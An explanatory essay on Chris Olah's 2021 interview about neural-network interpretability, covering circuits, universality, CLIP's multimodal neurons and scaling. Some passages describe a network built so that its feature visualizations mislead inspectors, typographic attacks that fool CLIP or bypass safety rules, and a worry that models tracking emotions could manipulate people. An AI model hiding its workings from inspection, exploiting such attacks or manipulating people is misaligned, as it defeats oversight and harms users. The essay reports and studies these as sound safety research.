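# Chris Olah's 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours on circuits and interpretability for AI safety

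## The interview and Olah's method: features and circuits

*Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* is a long podcast interview about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an artificial neural network. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released it on 4 August 2021. The producers edited it together from several recording sessions. At least one took place months before the release, since the host, Rob Wiblin, describes an article from March 2021 as a couple of weeks old. He also says that this was Olah's first long interview.

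Olah had worked on interpretability for about seven years, on and off. He spent four years at Google Brain building tools to visualise neural networks, then led OpenAI's interpretability team, Clarity, until December 2020. He left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic, a company that works on large AI models and their safety.

The conversation draws mainly on two articles. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), opened a series called the Circuits thread in Distill, an online journal Olah helped found. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (March 2021) is about CLIP, a model that pairs images with captions. Olah's method comes from the Circuits thread, and nearly all of its worked examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google.

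### Neurons as variables, weights as code

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes the numbers that come out of the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds up the results. If the total is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, the output is

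max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

A positive weight means the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means the earlier neuron inhibits it. A neuron "fires" when its output is well above zero. The designers fix which neurons connect to which. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. InceptionV1 learned this way from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by categories that include more than a hundred breeds of dog, without any labels for curves or animals' ears.

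Training a neural network produces a program, in the form of millions of numbers, that sorts photographs better than any program people know how to write by hand. Olah wants to understand how that program works. He told 80,000 Hours that he had first tried grander approaches, such as studying the topology of how networks transform their data, and that most had failed. He settled on the "almost stupidly simple" approach of finding out what each neuron does, then looking at how the neurons connect.

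Olah compares a neural network to computer code, with neurons as the variables and weights as the instructions that act on them. You can't follow the instructions until you know what the variables hold. Olah (2020), in the lecture slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, illustrated this with a program in which every line reads "is_line = ???" or "is_dog = ???". The same problem explains why, as he had noticed, researchers often inspect the weights of a network's first layer but almost never those of other layers. The first layer's weights act directly on the picture's red, green and blue values, which need no explaining. To understand the weights in any later layer, somebody first has to work out what the neurons represent.

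Olah and his colleagues define a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer that gives a single number for any input. They mostly use the simplest combination, a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the interview, Olah calls it a partial program that builds later features out of earlier ones.

### Feature visualization

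The obvious way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that make it fire. Photographs contain many things at once, though. One neuron in Olah's slides fires for pictures of dog heads, but since every dog head has a snout and fur, the neuron might be responding to just one of those.

Feature visualization goes the other way and builds an image to order. It starts from random noise, x. For every pixel, the computer works out how a small change would affect the neuron's output a(x), and then it changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the output:

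x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η is a small step size. Repeat this enough times and you get an image that makes the neuron fire very strongly. For the dog neuron, the image contained eyes, snout and fur in something like the layout of a head.

Olah argues that the technique separates correlation from causation, because the final image contains only what raises the neuron's output. That's true of the artificial image, but a photograph could excite the same neuron in a different way.

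Wiblin asked why the images look psychedelic. Olah's main answer was that they are extreme stimuli, so we should expect extreme colours. Some neurons also respond to any difference in colour across an edge. His team used the images as variable names, since a small image of a car is easier to remember than "mixed4c:447".

### The curve detector

The team's most thorough work is on a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

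The layer before contains cruder curve detectors. Take one of these and one full detector that prefers the same orientation. The full detector reads the early detector's output at 25 neighbouring positions in the image, in a 5×5 grid, so 25 weights connect the two. If e is the early detector's output at a given position and w the weight there, the early detector contributes

Σ w·e, summed over the 25 positions.

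Plotted as a small picture, those weights form a curve. The positive weights lie along an arc, with weights near zero or slightly negative around it. In a made-up example, five cells along the arc each have a weight of 1 and the early detector outputs 2 at each of them, so they contribute 10 in total. A stray bit of curve that crosses the arc in one cell contributes only 2. The full detector therefore fires when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one.

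Early detectors with the opposite orientation connect through negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. Those with a slightly different tilt have stronger weights at the end of the arc where they fit better. For a full detector with another orientation, the whole pattern of weights rotates to match. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their grids simplify the real connection, which passes through a narrow intermediate step. The grids multiply the two steps together and ignore one of the max(0, …) operations along the way.

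Is it really a curve detector, though? *Zoom In* offers seven arguments:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain imperfect or tilted ones.
3. Artificial curves excite it only near its preferred orientation, across many curvatures and backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly.
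4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one detector, it gradually stops firing and the next one in the family starts.
5. The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of firing, though there are many small weights that nobody has explained.
6. The later neurons that rely on it respond to things like circles and spirals.
7. Weights that a person writes by hand, following this account, give neurons that behave much like the originals.

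The paper acknowledges that these arguments don't rule out a response to some other, rare stimulus. But together they are strong because they would go wrong for different reasons. A flaw in the visualization, for example, would not obviously affect a test with drawn curves or make the weights form an arc.

The hand-written version is the most demanding test. Olah's slides describe it as a "clean room" copy, the software term for a program rewritten from an understanding of what it does, without copying its code. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the copy with the original on artificial curves, and the hand-made neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah told 80,000 Hours that one can even replace the original part of the network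 with such a copy.

The result is impressive, but it is only approximate. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that the hand-coded neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He listed colour among the things still to add. He also suggested testing the claimed algorithm with causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research. Causal scrubbing replaces internal activity with activity from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that this should make no difference, then checks whether the model still behaves the same way.

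A working copy shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm and nothing else. The unexplained small weights could well matter more for messy photographs than for clean drawings. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a later post about language models, cites earlier work in which researchers got good performance on vision tasks by masking out parts of a network with random weights. A search for a circuit that works can therefore find one that the network never used. This is less of a risk for the curve copy, because a person wrote it from an explanation instead of searching for it.

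### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve circuit mostly concerns two adjacent layers and a simple shape, while Olah's other main example in the interview spans four layers and involves a much more complicated object.

InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. Over three layers, one group of them detects dog heads facing left, and a mirror-image group detects dog heads facing right. At each step the two groups inhibit each other because, as Olah put it, "A dog's head can only be facing left or right." Another neuron then takes input from both groups and fires for a head facing either way.

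In a simplified version of the circuit, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The two pathways compute L = max(0, l − r) and R = max(0, r − l), and the final neuron computes L + R. Strong evidence for one direction activates the final neuron, but equal evidence for both cancels out, so Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The real weights also depend on position. The neurons for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Where the pathways join, the regions that excite the final neuron extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snouts can end up in the same place.

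The surprise is that training found this at all. A lazier network could just check for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in roughly the same area, and it would probably do fine on most photographs. (There are more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so the tidy version isn't the full story.)

The evidence for the dog-head circuit is weaker than for curves. There is no hand-written dog-head detector. For high-level neurons like these, *Zoom In* treats feature visualization and example photographs together as a strong argument, and leaves testing the circuit by editing its weights to a later article. Olah reports one such edit in his slides. Removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the right kind of experiment because the account of the circuit predicts that particular failure. He doesn't say in the slides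 how often it happened, or what happened to animals facing left.

### Interpretability as a natural science

People argue a lot over results like these, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that a colleague he respected had once called all interpretability research "bullshit". Following a suggestion from Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, Olah suggests that people disagree so much because interpretability resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field. Researchers in such a field don't yet broadly agree, as they would in a mature science, on which questions matter and what counts as an answer, and they tend to borrow standards from neighbouring fields.

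Olah sees two borrowed standards for judging interpretability research. Machine learning researchers want a benchmark that scores how interpretable something is. Researchers in human-computer interaction want user studies that test whether an explanation helped people or improved their predictions. Olah thinks both are legitimate, but they measure whether an explanation is useful, and he would rather ask whether it is true. Following biology, he treats the network as an organism, makes claims about its parts, and tries to prove those claims wrong.

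It is very hard to say anything both precise and correct about an entire network. For a small circuit, Olah and colleagues argue, you can predict what will change if you edit a weight, then make the edit to test the prediction. Olah accepts that each such claim covers very little of the network. He hopes circuits can play the role in interpretability that axioms play in mathematics, so that when people disagree about a larger claim, they can reduce it to claims about circuits.

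Philosophers of science have welcomed the comparison. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the curve circuit as a representative example of mechanistic explanation, the kind biologists give when they explain how a cell or an organ works. The researcher breaks a system into parts, works out what each part does, and can then put the parts back together as a working model. The hand-written curve detectors are a literal example of that optional last step.

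Olah's suspicion of summary statistics is more debatable. He cites Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same means and standard deviations that look nothing alike when plotted. He says you might learn something about a car from five numbers, but you couldn't build one from them. Early microscopists' observation of cells was also a qualitative result, and an important one.

These are fair reasons to look closely at individual circuits, but striking examples don't show how typical they are. That requires counting, and Olah's own slides include the counts. Of roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, the team believed it understood about 3,000 quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. These summary statistics are better evidence of the state of the project than any single example, such as a dog head.

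### How far to trust the pictures

The sharpest criticism of the method came two years after the interview, when Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons in *Don't trust your eyes* to doubt that feature visualizations are reliable.

They began by building a network that lies. Take a neuron F that responds to feathers and a neuron D that responds to donuts. Add a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. Telling these apart is easy, and E got it right 99.49% of the time. In outline, with k a very large number, the circuit is:

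B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C

Neuron A behaves like the feather neuron on photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. E causes the switch by shutting off B on photographs and C during visualization. When the researchers did this to the entire last layer of InceptionV1, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

That requires somebody to tamper with the network, which nobody did to the model in the Circuits thread, so they also tested the ordinary InceptionV1. Each neuron in its last layer stands for one class, such as cats. If the visualization of the cat neuron shows how the network recognizes cats, then feeding it back through the network should activate roughly the same neurons as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity at each layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes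 score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved that the problem has no general fix. A visualization shows where a function reaches its maximum, and at best its minimum too, but many functions share those points and differ everywhere else. Without other information, you can guess that the output for any input is halfway between the highest and lowest, and you will be off by at most half the range. They showed that for neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualization guarantees a smaller error.

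This does not much weaken Olah's case for curve detectors. The theorem applies to someone who has only the visualization, while the curve work also used the weights, the drawn curves and the copy. The similarity test used last-layer neurons, whose visualizations depend on the whole network, whereas curve detectors are a few layers from the pixels. Olah had already conceded part of the point in a 2017 article on the technique, where he warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". *Zoom In* combines feature visualization with other evidence. Geirhos and colleagues, who thank Olah for discussions, similarly recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods.

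The evidence for the dog heads is weaker than for the curve family. It relies much more on the pictures, and the claim that the pictures separate correlation from causation looks a good deal weaker for photographs than it sounded in the interview. The same is true of many of the 3,000 neurons that the team counted as understood. It seems unlikely that more than a few of them were studied nearly as thoroughly as the curve family.

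Another doubt is whether single neurons are the right parts to study. *Zoom In* acknowledged that some neurons respond to several unrelated things and called this a major obstacle, but later work found complications even among the curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Gorton found extra curve features at orientations where no neuron in the family responds, so *Zoom In* overstated the family's coverage when it claimed the full 360 degrees. A "double curve" neuron, which fires for two very different orientations, split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double one, which shrank as Gorton pushed the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time.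 Gorton describes the work as an early report based on examples.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) went further in *Structuring Sparsity*. Their team included Nick Cammarata, who did much of the original curve work. Using a tool that looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones, they found that the curve neurons all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth surface inside the space of the layer's possible activity. On this account, the neurons still detect curves and their weights still contain the arc, but each neuron samples the same underlying feature at a different point. The definition of a feature as a direction therefore doesn't quite fit the example that Olah's team studied most closely.

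## Universality and multimodal neurons

Nearly all of this work was on a single image classifier. If every new network had completely different parts, researchers would have to start from scratch with each one.

Olah thinks researchers won't have to start from scratch with each new neural network. He told 80,000 Hours that networks with different designs and training images keep forming the same features and circuits, which he calls universality. He compares interpretability to early anatomy, which would have been much duller if no two animals had a heart in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that in the best case, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. In the worst case, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

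In the interview, Olah moves quickly between three claims about universality: that similar features form in different networks, that the same circuits connect those features, and, more tentatively, that brains share some of them. These claims need different kinds of evidence, because two networks could both detect curves using detectors built in unrelated ways, and you can't find out what a brain does by looking at more networks.

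### What the evidence was in 2020

In the interview, Olah says a new network is "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together." About a year before the recording, *Zoom In* said far more cautiously that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal".

The paper showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four image classifiers with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The team had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes and buildings. They reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, but did not give the number of models or a measure of how closely the neurons matched.

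Earlier researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated. Olah and colleagues did not consider this a proper test of universality, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire for mostly the same photographs. A proper test, they said, would require first establishing what a feature is, then showing that this feature, and not just a correlated one, forms in many models. Showing that the circuits match as well would require finding the same pattern of weights between matching features, over several layers, in each model.

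### High-low frequency detectors

By the time of the interview, researchers had run something close to that test on one family of neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits thread, describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each fires when one side of its patch of the image is full of fine detail (high frequency) and the other side is smooth (low frequency). Examples include a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. Each neuron prefers a particular orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

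Olah likes this example because he had never heard anyone predict it. That counts in its favour, since nobody can say the team found it because they expected to.

There was more than one way for the network to build such a detector. It could have started from earlier neurons that already had an orientation. The weights mostly show something simpler. One group of earlier neurons responds to detail in general, another responds to smoothness in general, and each detector arranges the same two groups differently in space. If H(p) and L(p) are the responses of the detail group and the smoothness group at position p, the detector computes roughly

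max(0, Σ s(p) · (H(p) − L(p))),

where s(p) is positive on the side that should be detailed and negative on the side that should be smooth. Take one position on each side, with s = 1 on the left and s = −1 on the right, and suppose detail gives H = 3 and L = 0 while smoothness gives H = 0 and L = 3. A detailed left and a smooth right add up to 3 + 3 = 6. If both sides are detailed, the total is 3 − 3 = 0. Swap the two sides and you get −6, which the neuron turns into zero.

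The next layer uses these neurons mainly to find the edges of objects. Eight of the twenty neurons in that layer with the strongest connections to them help detect boundaries, often regardless of which side is more detailed.

The researchers then found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also used non-negative matrix factorization to split the incoming weights into two patterns for AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each network had one pattern for detail and one for smoothness. The researchers chose the number of patterns, but nothing in the technique forced them to be detail and smoothness.

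This is evidence that circuits recur, and it makes Olah's confidence in the interview easier to understand. But it covers only one family of early neurons and one step in their construction. Even here, "literally the same weights" is an overstatement, because the neurons' preferred orientations differ slightly between networks, so the neurons don't match up one to one. The networks share a family of detectors and a way of building them. That fits the later finding by Fel and colleagues that InceptionV1's curve neurons sample a single continuous surface at different points, since another network could sample the same surface at other points.

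### Wiblin's objection

Wiblin asked whether the networks look alike because everyone trains them on similar pictures. Researchers do seem to favor images of cats, dogs and landscapes.

Olah answered by pointing to the Places networks, which develop many of the same early features even though they are trained on buildings and scenes. He granted that the later layers differ. A Places network has neurons for the angle from which you see a building, but none of the many dog neurons found in an ImageNet model.

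This addresses the dogs, but it only partly answers the objection. Places is still a set of photographs taken by people, and the blurred backgrounds that make high-low frequency detectors so useful come from camera lenses. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes that you could imagine an artificial set of images that wouldn't produce them. Its evidence from Places is also thin, consisting of three "candidate" detectors in one version of AlexNet, with no breakdown of their weights.

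Networks most likely share early features because photographs of our world have a lot in common. Olah might accept this explanation, since he suspects lines and edges are basic to any reasoning about images, though he called the idea that an alien's network would have them too "purely supposition". The reason they share features hardly matters to whether work on one model carries over to the next, as long as both learn from the same world. It would matter more for a claim about all possible vision systems. None of this evidence comes from language models, so it can't show whether they share features in the same way.

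### A similar detector in mice

By 2020, Olah and colleagues already had one weak argument that universality extends to brains. Neuroscientists believe that animals have curve detectors, but people knew this before anyone looked for curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" if researchers found a feature in artificial networks that biologists didn't know about, and biologists then found it in animals. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

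Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) report a result very close to this in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any picture. They then used the network to work out the image that should excite each neuron most, much as Olah's team uses feature visualization. For each neuron, they also made twenty more images that were as different from each other as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that maximum response. When they showed these images to the same mice, the real neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image.

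Many of the neurons responded most strongly to a fixed pattern in one part of their patch of the image and a particular texture in the other, where it mattered little which piece of the texture appeared. About three quarters of the neurons responded most strongly when the texture part had finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then took outlines of birds from photographs, filled the bird and the background with stripes, and ran the results through their model of the mouse. Of 1,200 neurons, 99.1% responded most strongly to an image with a boundary in it. For 39.2%, only the fineness of the stripes changed across that boundary.

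They write that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. An obvious worry is that the artificial network in the middle introduced the pattern. The team has good answers to some of this. The images worked on living neurons, and different network designs gave similar images. Simulated versions of two textbook types of visual neuron showed only a marginal frequency bias under the same procedure. However, the team ran the striped-bird test only in the model.

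The match isn't exact. InceptionV1's detectors combine detail in general with smoothness in general, while the mouse neurons are more selective. Giving a mouse neuron a texture that suited a different neuron cut its response to 74%, and replacing the fixed part with random bits of photographs cut it to 55%. The study also wasn't a blind test of Olah's prediction, since one of its co-authors, Sophia Sanborn, is thanked in the acknowledgements of *Zoom In* for discussing how the work related to neuroscience.

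The team seems to have become more careful about the comparison over time. In the abstract of a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks, and in the discussion they say only that the two kinds of system may share this feature.

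So brains, at least in mice, probably do share something like this feature, but whether they share the circuit is unknown. Using a detailed map of one mouse's cortex, Ding and colleagues examined 706 pairs of connected neurons and found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation than the neuron sending it input. That result doesn't show whether a mouse builds its detectors from one group of cells for detail and another for smoothness. The findings in mice also may not apply to people. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that mouse neurons in this area respond to orientation differently from those of primates, and Ding and colleagues leave the comparison with primates to future work.

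### CLIP and its multimodal neurons

The other parallel with brains that Olah describes is in the network's late layers. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP, where the features are much more abstract than curves and textures.

CLIP has two halves. One turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and the other does the same for a caption, v. Training takes a batch of images from the internet along with their captions and scores every possible pairing by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives u·v. Leaving out a scaling factor, the model's probability that caption j belongs to image i is

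exp(uᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·vₖ).

Training adjusts both halves to raise this number for the true pairs, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. After training, you can make a classifier just by writing captions. If the captions are "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", the model labels an image with whichever caption scores higher.

All the neurons in the study are on the image side, so one that responds to a word is responding to a picture of that word. The Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs of someone in the costume, comic-book drawings, actual spiders and the written word "spider". A yellow neuron fires for the colour and for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The mental-health neuron responds to words such as "depression" and "therapy", to insults such as "psycho", and more weakly to sad or stressed faces. Sport and exercise lower its activation.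 Region neurons respond to the place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and most common ethnicity of a part of the world, and many also respond to the right area of an unlabelled map.

Goh and colleagues surveyed the layer using feature visualizations and the photographs and images of words that most activated each neuron. They classified an apparently random sample of 50 neurons, of which 76% seemed interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%), 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% could not yet be interpreted.

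For a few neurons, the researchers also labelled hundreds of images by hand across the whole range of responses. An East Africa neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names, but its medium responses, which are much more common, were mostly related to ethnicity. The wider survey relied mostly on top examples, which would not have shown this.

The results include evidence for and against universality. Olah says the early layers of CLIP look much like those of other vision models. Goh and colleagues also examined a version of CLIP that learned to write out text instead of matching captions, and its features seemed pretty similar. But which abstract neurons form depends partly on chance. Donald Trump is the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model they checked. Every model has an Australia neuron, but some have no neuron for the UK and seem to group it with Europe.

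A model can recognise something without having a dedicated neuron for it, though. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary released alongside the paper, reports that CLIP could often identify the team's own photos as coming from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, although the team never found a San Francisco neuron. Models might therefore share more than comparing single neurons would show.

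Goh and colleagues also noticed that CLIP's neurons fall into a rough hierarchy, with groups such as birds, dogs and string instruments, that resembles the one behind ImageNet's categories. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so they suggest such hierarchies may be universal. Wiblin's objection applies fully here, since people wrote CLIP's captions and drew up ImageNet's categories, and both hierarchies could simply reflect how people sort things.

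### The Halle Berry neuron

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients had recorded neurons that responded to particular celebrities. One neuron fired for photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron also responds to photographs, drawings and text. For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a face detector from InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. This difference between the two models is what makes people want to say CLIP has concepts.

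When Wiblin suggested that these neurons represent concepts, Olah hesitated: "I feel really nervous to describe these as being about concepts". He found the word tempting and thought much of what it implies would be true, but he considered it a charged word that people might strongly disagree with. The paper also avoids the term "concept neurons" and instead compares them to the topic features that language models learn. That seems the better description, because the Obama neuron also fires a little for Michelle Obama and for American flags, as you would expect from a detector for things that appear in the same captions.

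CLIP's ability to read is also less surprising than the comparison with the brain suggests. The model is trained to match pictures with text, and a picture that contains the word "spider" very likely has a caption about spiders, so training directly rewards it for connecting the two. CLIP's neurons resemble the human ones in what they respond to, but nobody has shown that the two systems produce those responses in the same way.

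Olah counts multimodal neurons as some evidence that neural networks are "doing something quite genuinely interesting" inside. This bears on the urgency of AI safety, which some people doubt because they think the networks only look competent.

### The apple and the iPod

If you stick a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP calls the apple an iPod. Goh and colleagues report that for a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, CLIP put the probability of an iPod at 95.5% and of a meerkat at 0.2%. OpenAI calls this a typographic attack and points out that it requires only a pen and paper.

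The mistake is partly due to the choice of captions, since neither "apple" nor "iPod" describes an apple with a note on it. Better-worded captions make the mistake much less common, which suggests that the model detects both the fruit and the label.

Olah cared about the trick mainly as a check on the research. It is easy to fool yourself about what a neuron does, so he likes results that lead to a concrete prediction about behaviour. The finance neuron is a better example of this than the apple. It responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", and the researchers used the string to make it fire and got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Anyone who knew that CLIP could recognise text might have thought of the apple trick without looking at a single neuron. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the attacks after the discovery that it was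 using text to classify images.

Wiblin also proposed looking for mistakes that people and networks share, and Olah said the CLIP work contained an example. He may have meant the Stroop effect, since the paper cites J. R. Stroop's 1935 study. People are slower to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour. If so, the parallel is loose, because conflicting text slows people down but doesn't make them mistake an apple for an iPod, as it did CLIP.

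Olah thought some people were overestimating the danger and said he wouldn't be surprised if there was "a relatively easy solution". Four years later there was no settled fix, and *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes CLIP models as still vulnerable. By then developers had built CLIP into image generators and chatbots that accept pictures, so text in a picture could also make these systems generate malicious images or bypass their safety rules.

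The published version of that paper, *Dyslexify*, offers a fairly simple defence. The researchers traced the reading ability to particular attention heads, components that move information between parts of the image, in the later half of the model. Switching those heads off raised performance on a test with misleading text by up to 22.06%, with no retraining. Olah was half right, because an easy partial fix exists but took years to arrive. It's also a good result for his side of the field. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he knew of no compelling case where understanding a network had helped anyone improve it, and here the repair came from finding a circuit. The drawback is that a model that ignores text is less useful when the text matters.

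### What Olah infers about bias and manipulation

Olah told 80,000 Hours that CLIP has a neuron for almost every trait that American law protects from discrimination. The list includes age, gender, religion, pregnancy, parenthood, disability and mental health, with race closely tied to the region neurons. Researchers already watch for bias about race and gender. Olah said a model like CLIP could just as easily discriminate against parents, for example, and hardly anyone would think to check.

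Olah and the paper both accept that having a neuron for a trait is not itself a bias. CLIP has a neuron for offensive content, which might help it match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. Wiblin guessed that if such neurons were trained away, the same information would end up somewhere harder to see. Olah agreed that removing them would be tricky, and said he would rather have models that understand offensive material and respond to it well.

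The neurons' groupings are more direct evidence of bias. One neuron responds to "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check that this wasn't limited to one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared the whole layer's responses to pictures of different words. On a scale where 1 means identical, "Muslims" scored 0.52 for similarity to "Terrorist", the highest of any word that didn't contain "terror". OpenAI also reports a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. These ugly associations probably affect the model's output at least sometimes, but they were measured inside CLIP, and learning how often it treats people unfairly would require testing it on a real task.

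Olah says about 5% of the last layer deals with geography, which is reasonably close to Goh and colleagues' estimate of 4%. The share is 2.5% (64 neurons) if all five of a neuron's top words must be place words, and as high as 8% under a looser definition. Olah says he wouldn't have guessed this "in a hundred years", and he uses it to argue against deciding in advance what a network contains and then searching for it.

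His most speculative worry is about CLIP's dozens of emotion neurons, which respond to smiles, tears, body language and words like "joy". He thinks researchers should closely watch anything that looks like social intelligence, because a system that can track people's feelings is better placed to manipulate them. He added that CLIP hadn't reached that point yet. A neuron that helps caption a photograph of someone crying has no goal that manipulation would serve, and the paper notes that it detects signs of an emotion, which the person may not feel. The worry makes more sense for the language models he mentions next, which could already track what several people in a conversation believed and felt.

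## Whether the method can work on large models

Even if universality holds, it helps little when a single network is too big to understand. Olah told 80,000 Hours that scaling is "probably the thing that I'm most scared of". The largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters:

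175,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3,500,000.

That makes 3.5 million pieces the size of the best-understood circuit, or 3,500 for each of 1,000 auditors. At one piece a week, each auditor would need about 67 years. A week per piece is optimistic, since the curve detectors alone filled two papers. The estimate also holds only if a language model can be divided into pieces that people can understand separately.

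Olah still thought the approach more likely than not to overcome this, though he called himself "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

### The comparison with neuroscience

Wiblin pointed out that neuroscientists are still a long way from understanding the brain, even though they have worked on it for decades and far outnumber the people who study circuits. Olah agreed that this was a real concern, but he thought his own job was much easier, for reasons he had just listed in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

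Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, and only for a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, you can record every neuron's response to millions of pictures without noise, and the same neurons will be unchanged when you come back later. Even a full map of the brain's connections wouldn't show how strong each one is, or whether it excites or inhibits, whereas in an artificial network you can read the weights and edit them. Olah cites work in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues removed features from a game-playing network, which made it blind to one kind of enemy but left its other skills intact.

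Artificial networks also have far fewer neurons to study than brains do. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000. Much of the difference comes from weight-tying, which lets the network apply the same neuron at every position in the image, while a brain needs a separate copy for each. Olah estimates that weight-tying alone often cuts the number of distinct neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more.

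Weight-tying doesn't reduce the number of weights to study in GPT-3 below 175 billion, though, because that count already reflects the reuse of weights at every position in a text. Olah also cites the advantage that everyone can study the same network. This worked well for InceptionV1 but is weaker for commercial models whose weights are secret.

Having all the data doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists have little empirical evidence that their usual analysis tools are good at finding what they are looking for, and proposes testing them on artificial networks. If the tools are part of the reason neuroscience has progressed slowly, interpretability researchers who borrow them will have the same trouble, however good their data is. Reading algorithms off the weights is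 at least a different tool, which neuroscientists mostly can't use.

Olah made his case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee agrees with him that language models are easier to study than brains, and that failing to understand the models would be a bad sign for understanding the brain. The audience was less receptive and applauded an openly antagonistic question.

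### Do larger models have clearer features?

One of Olah's answers to the scaling problem is that each part of a larger model may be easier to understand. He thinks a weak model mixes concepts together because it lacks the capacity to build the right abstractions, and that features often become "crisper" as models improve.

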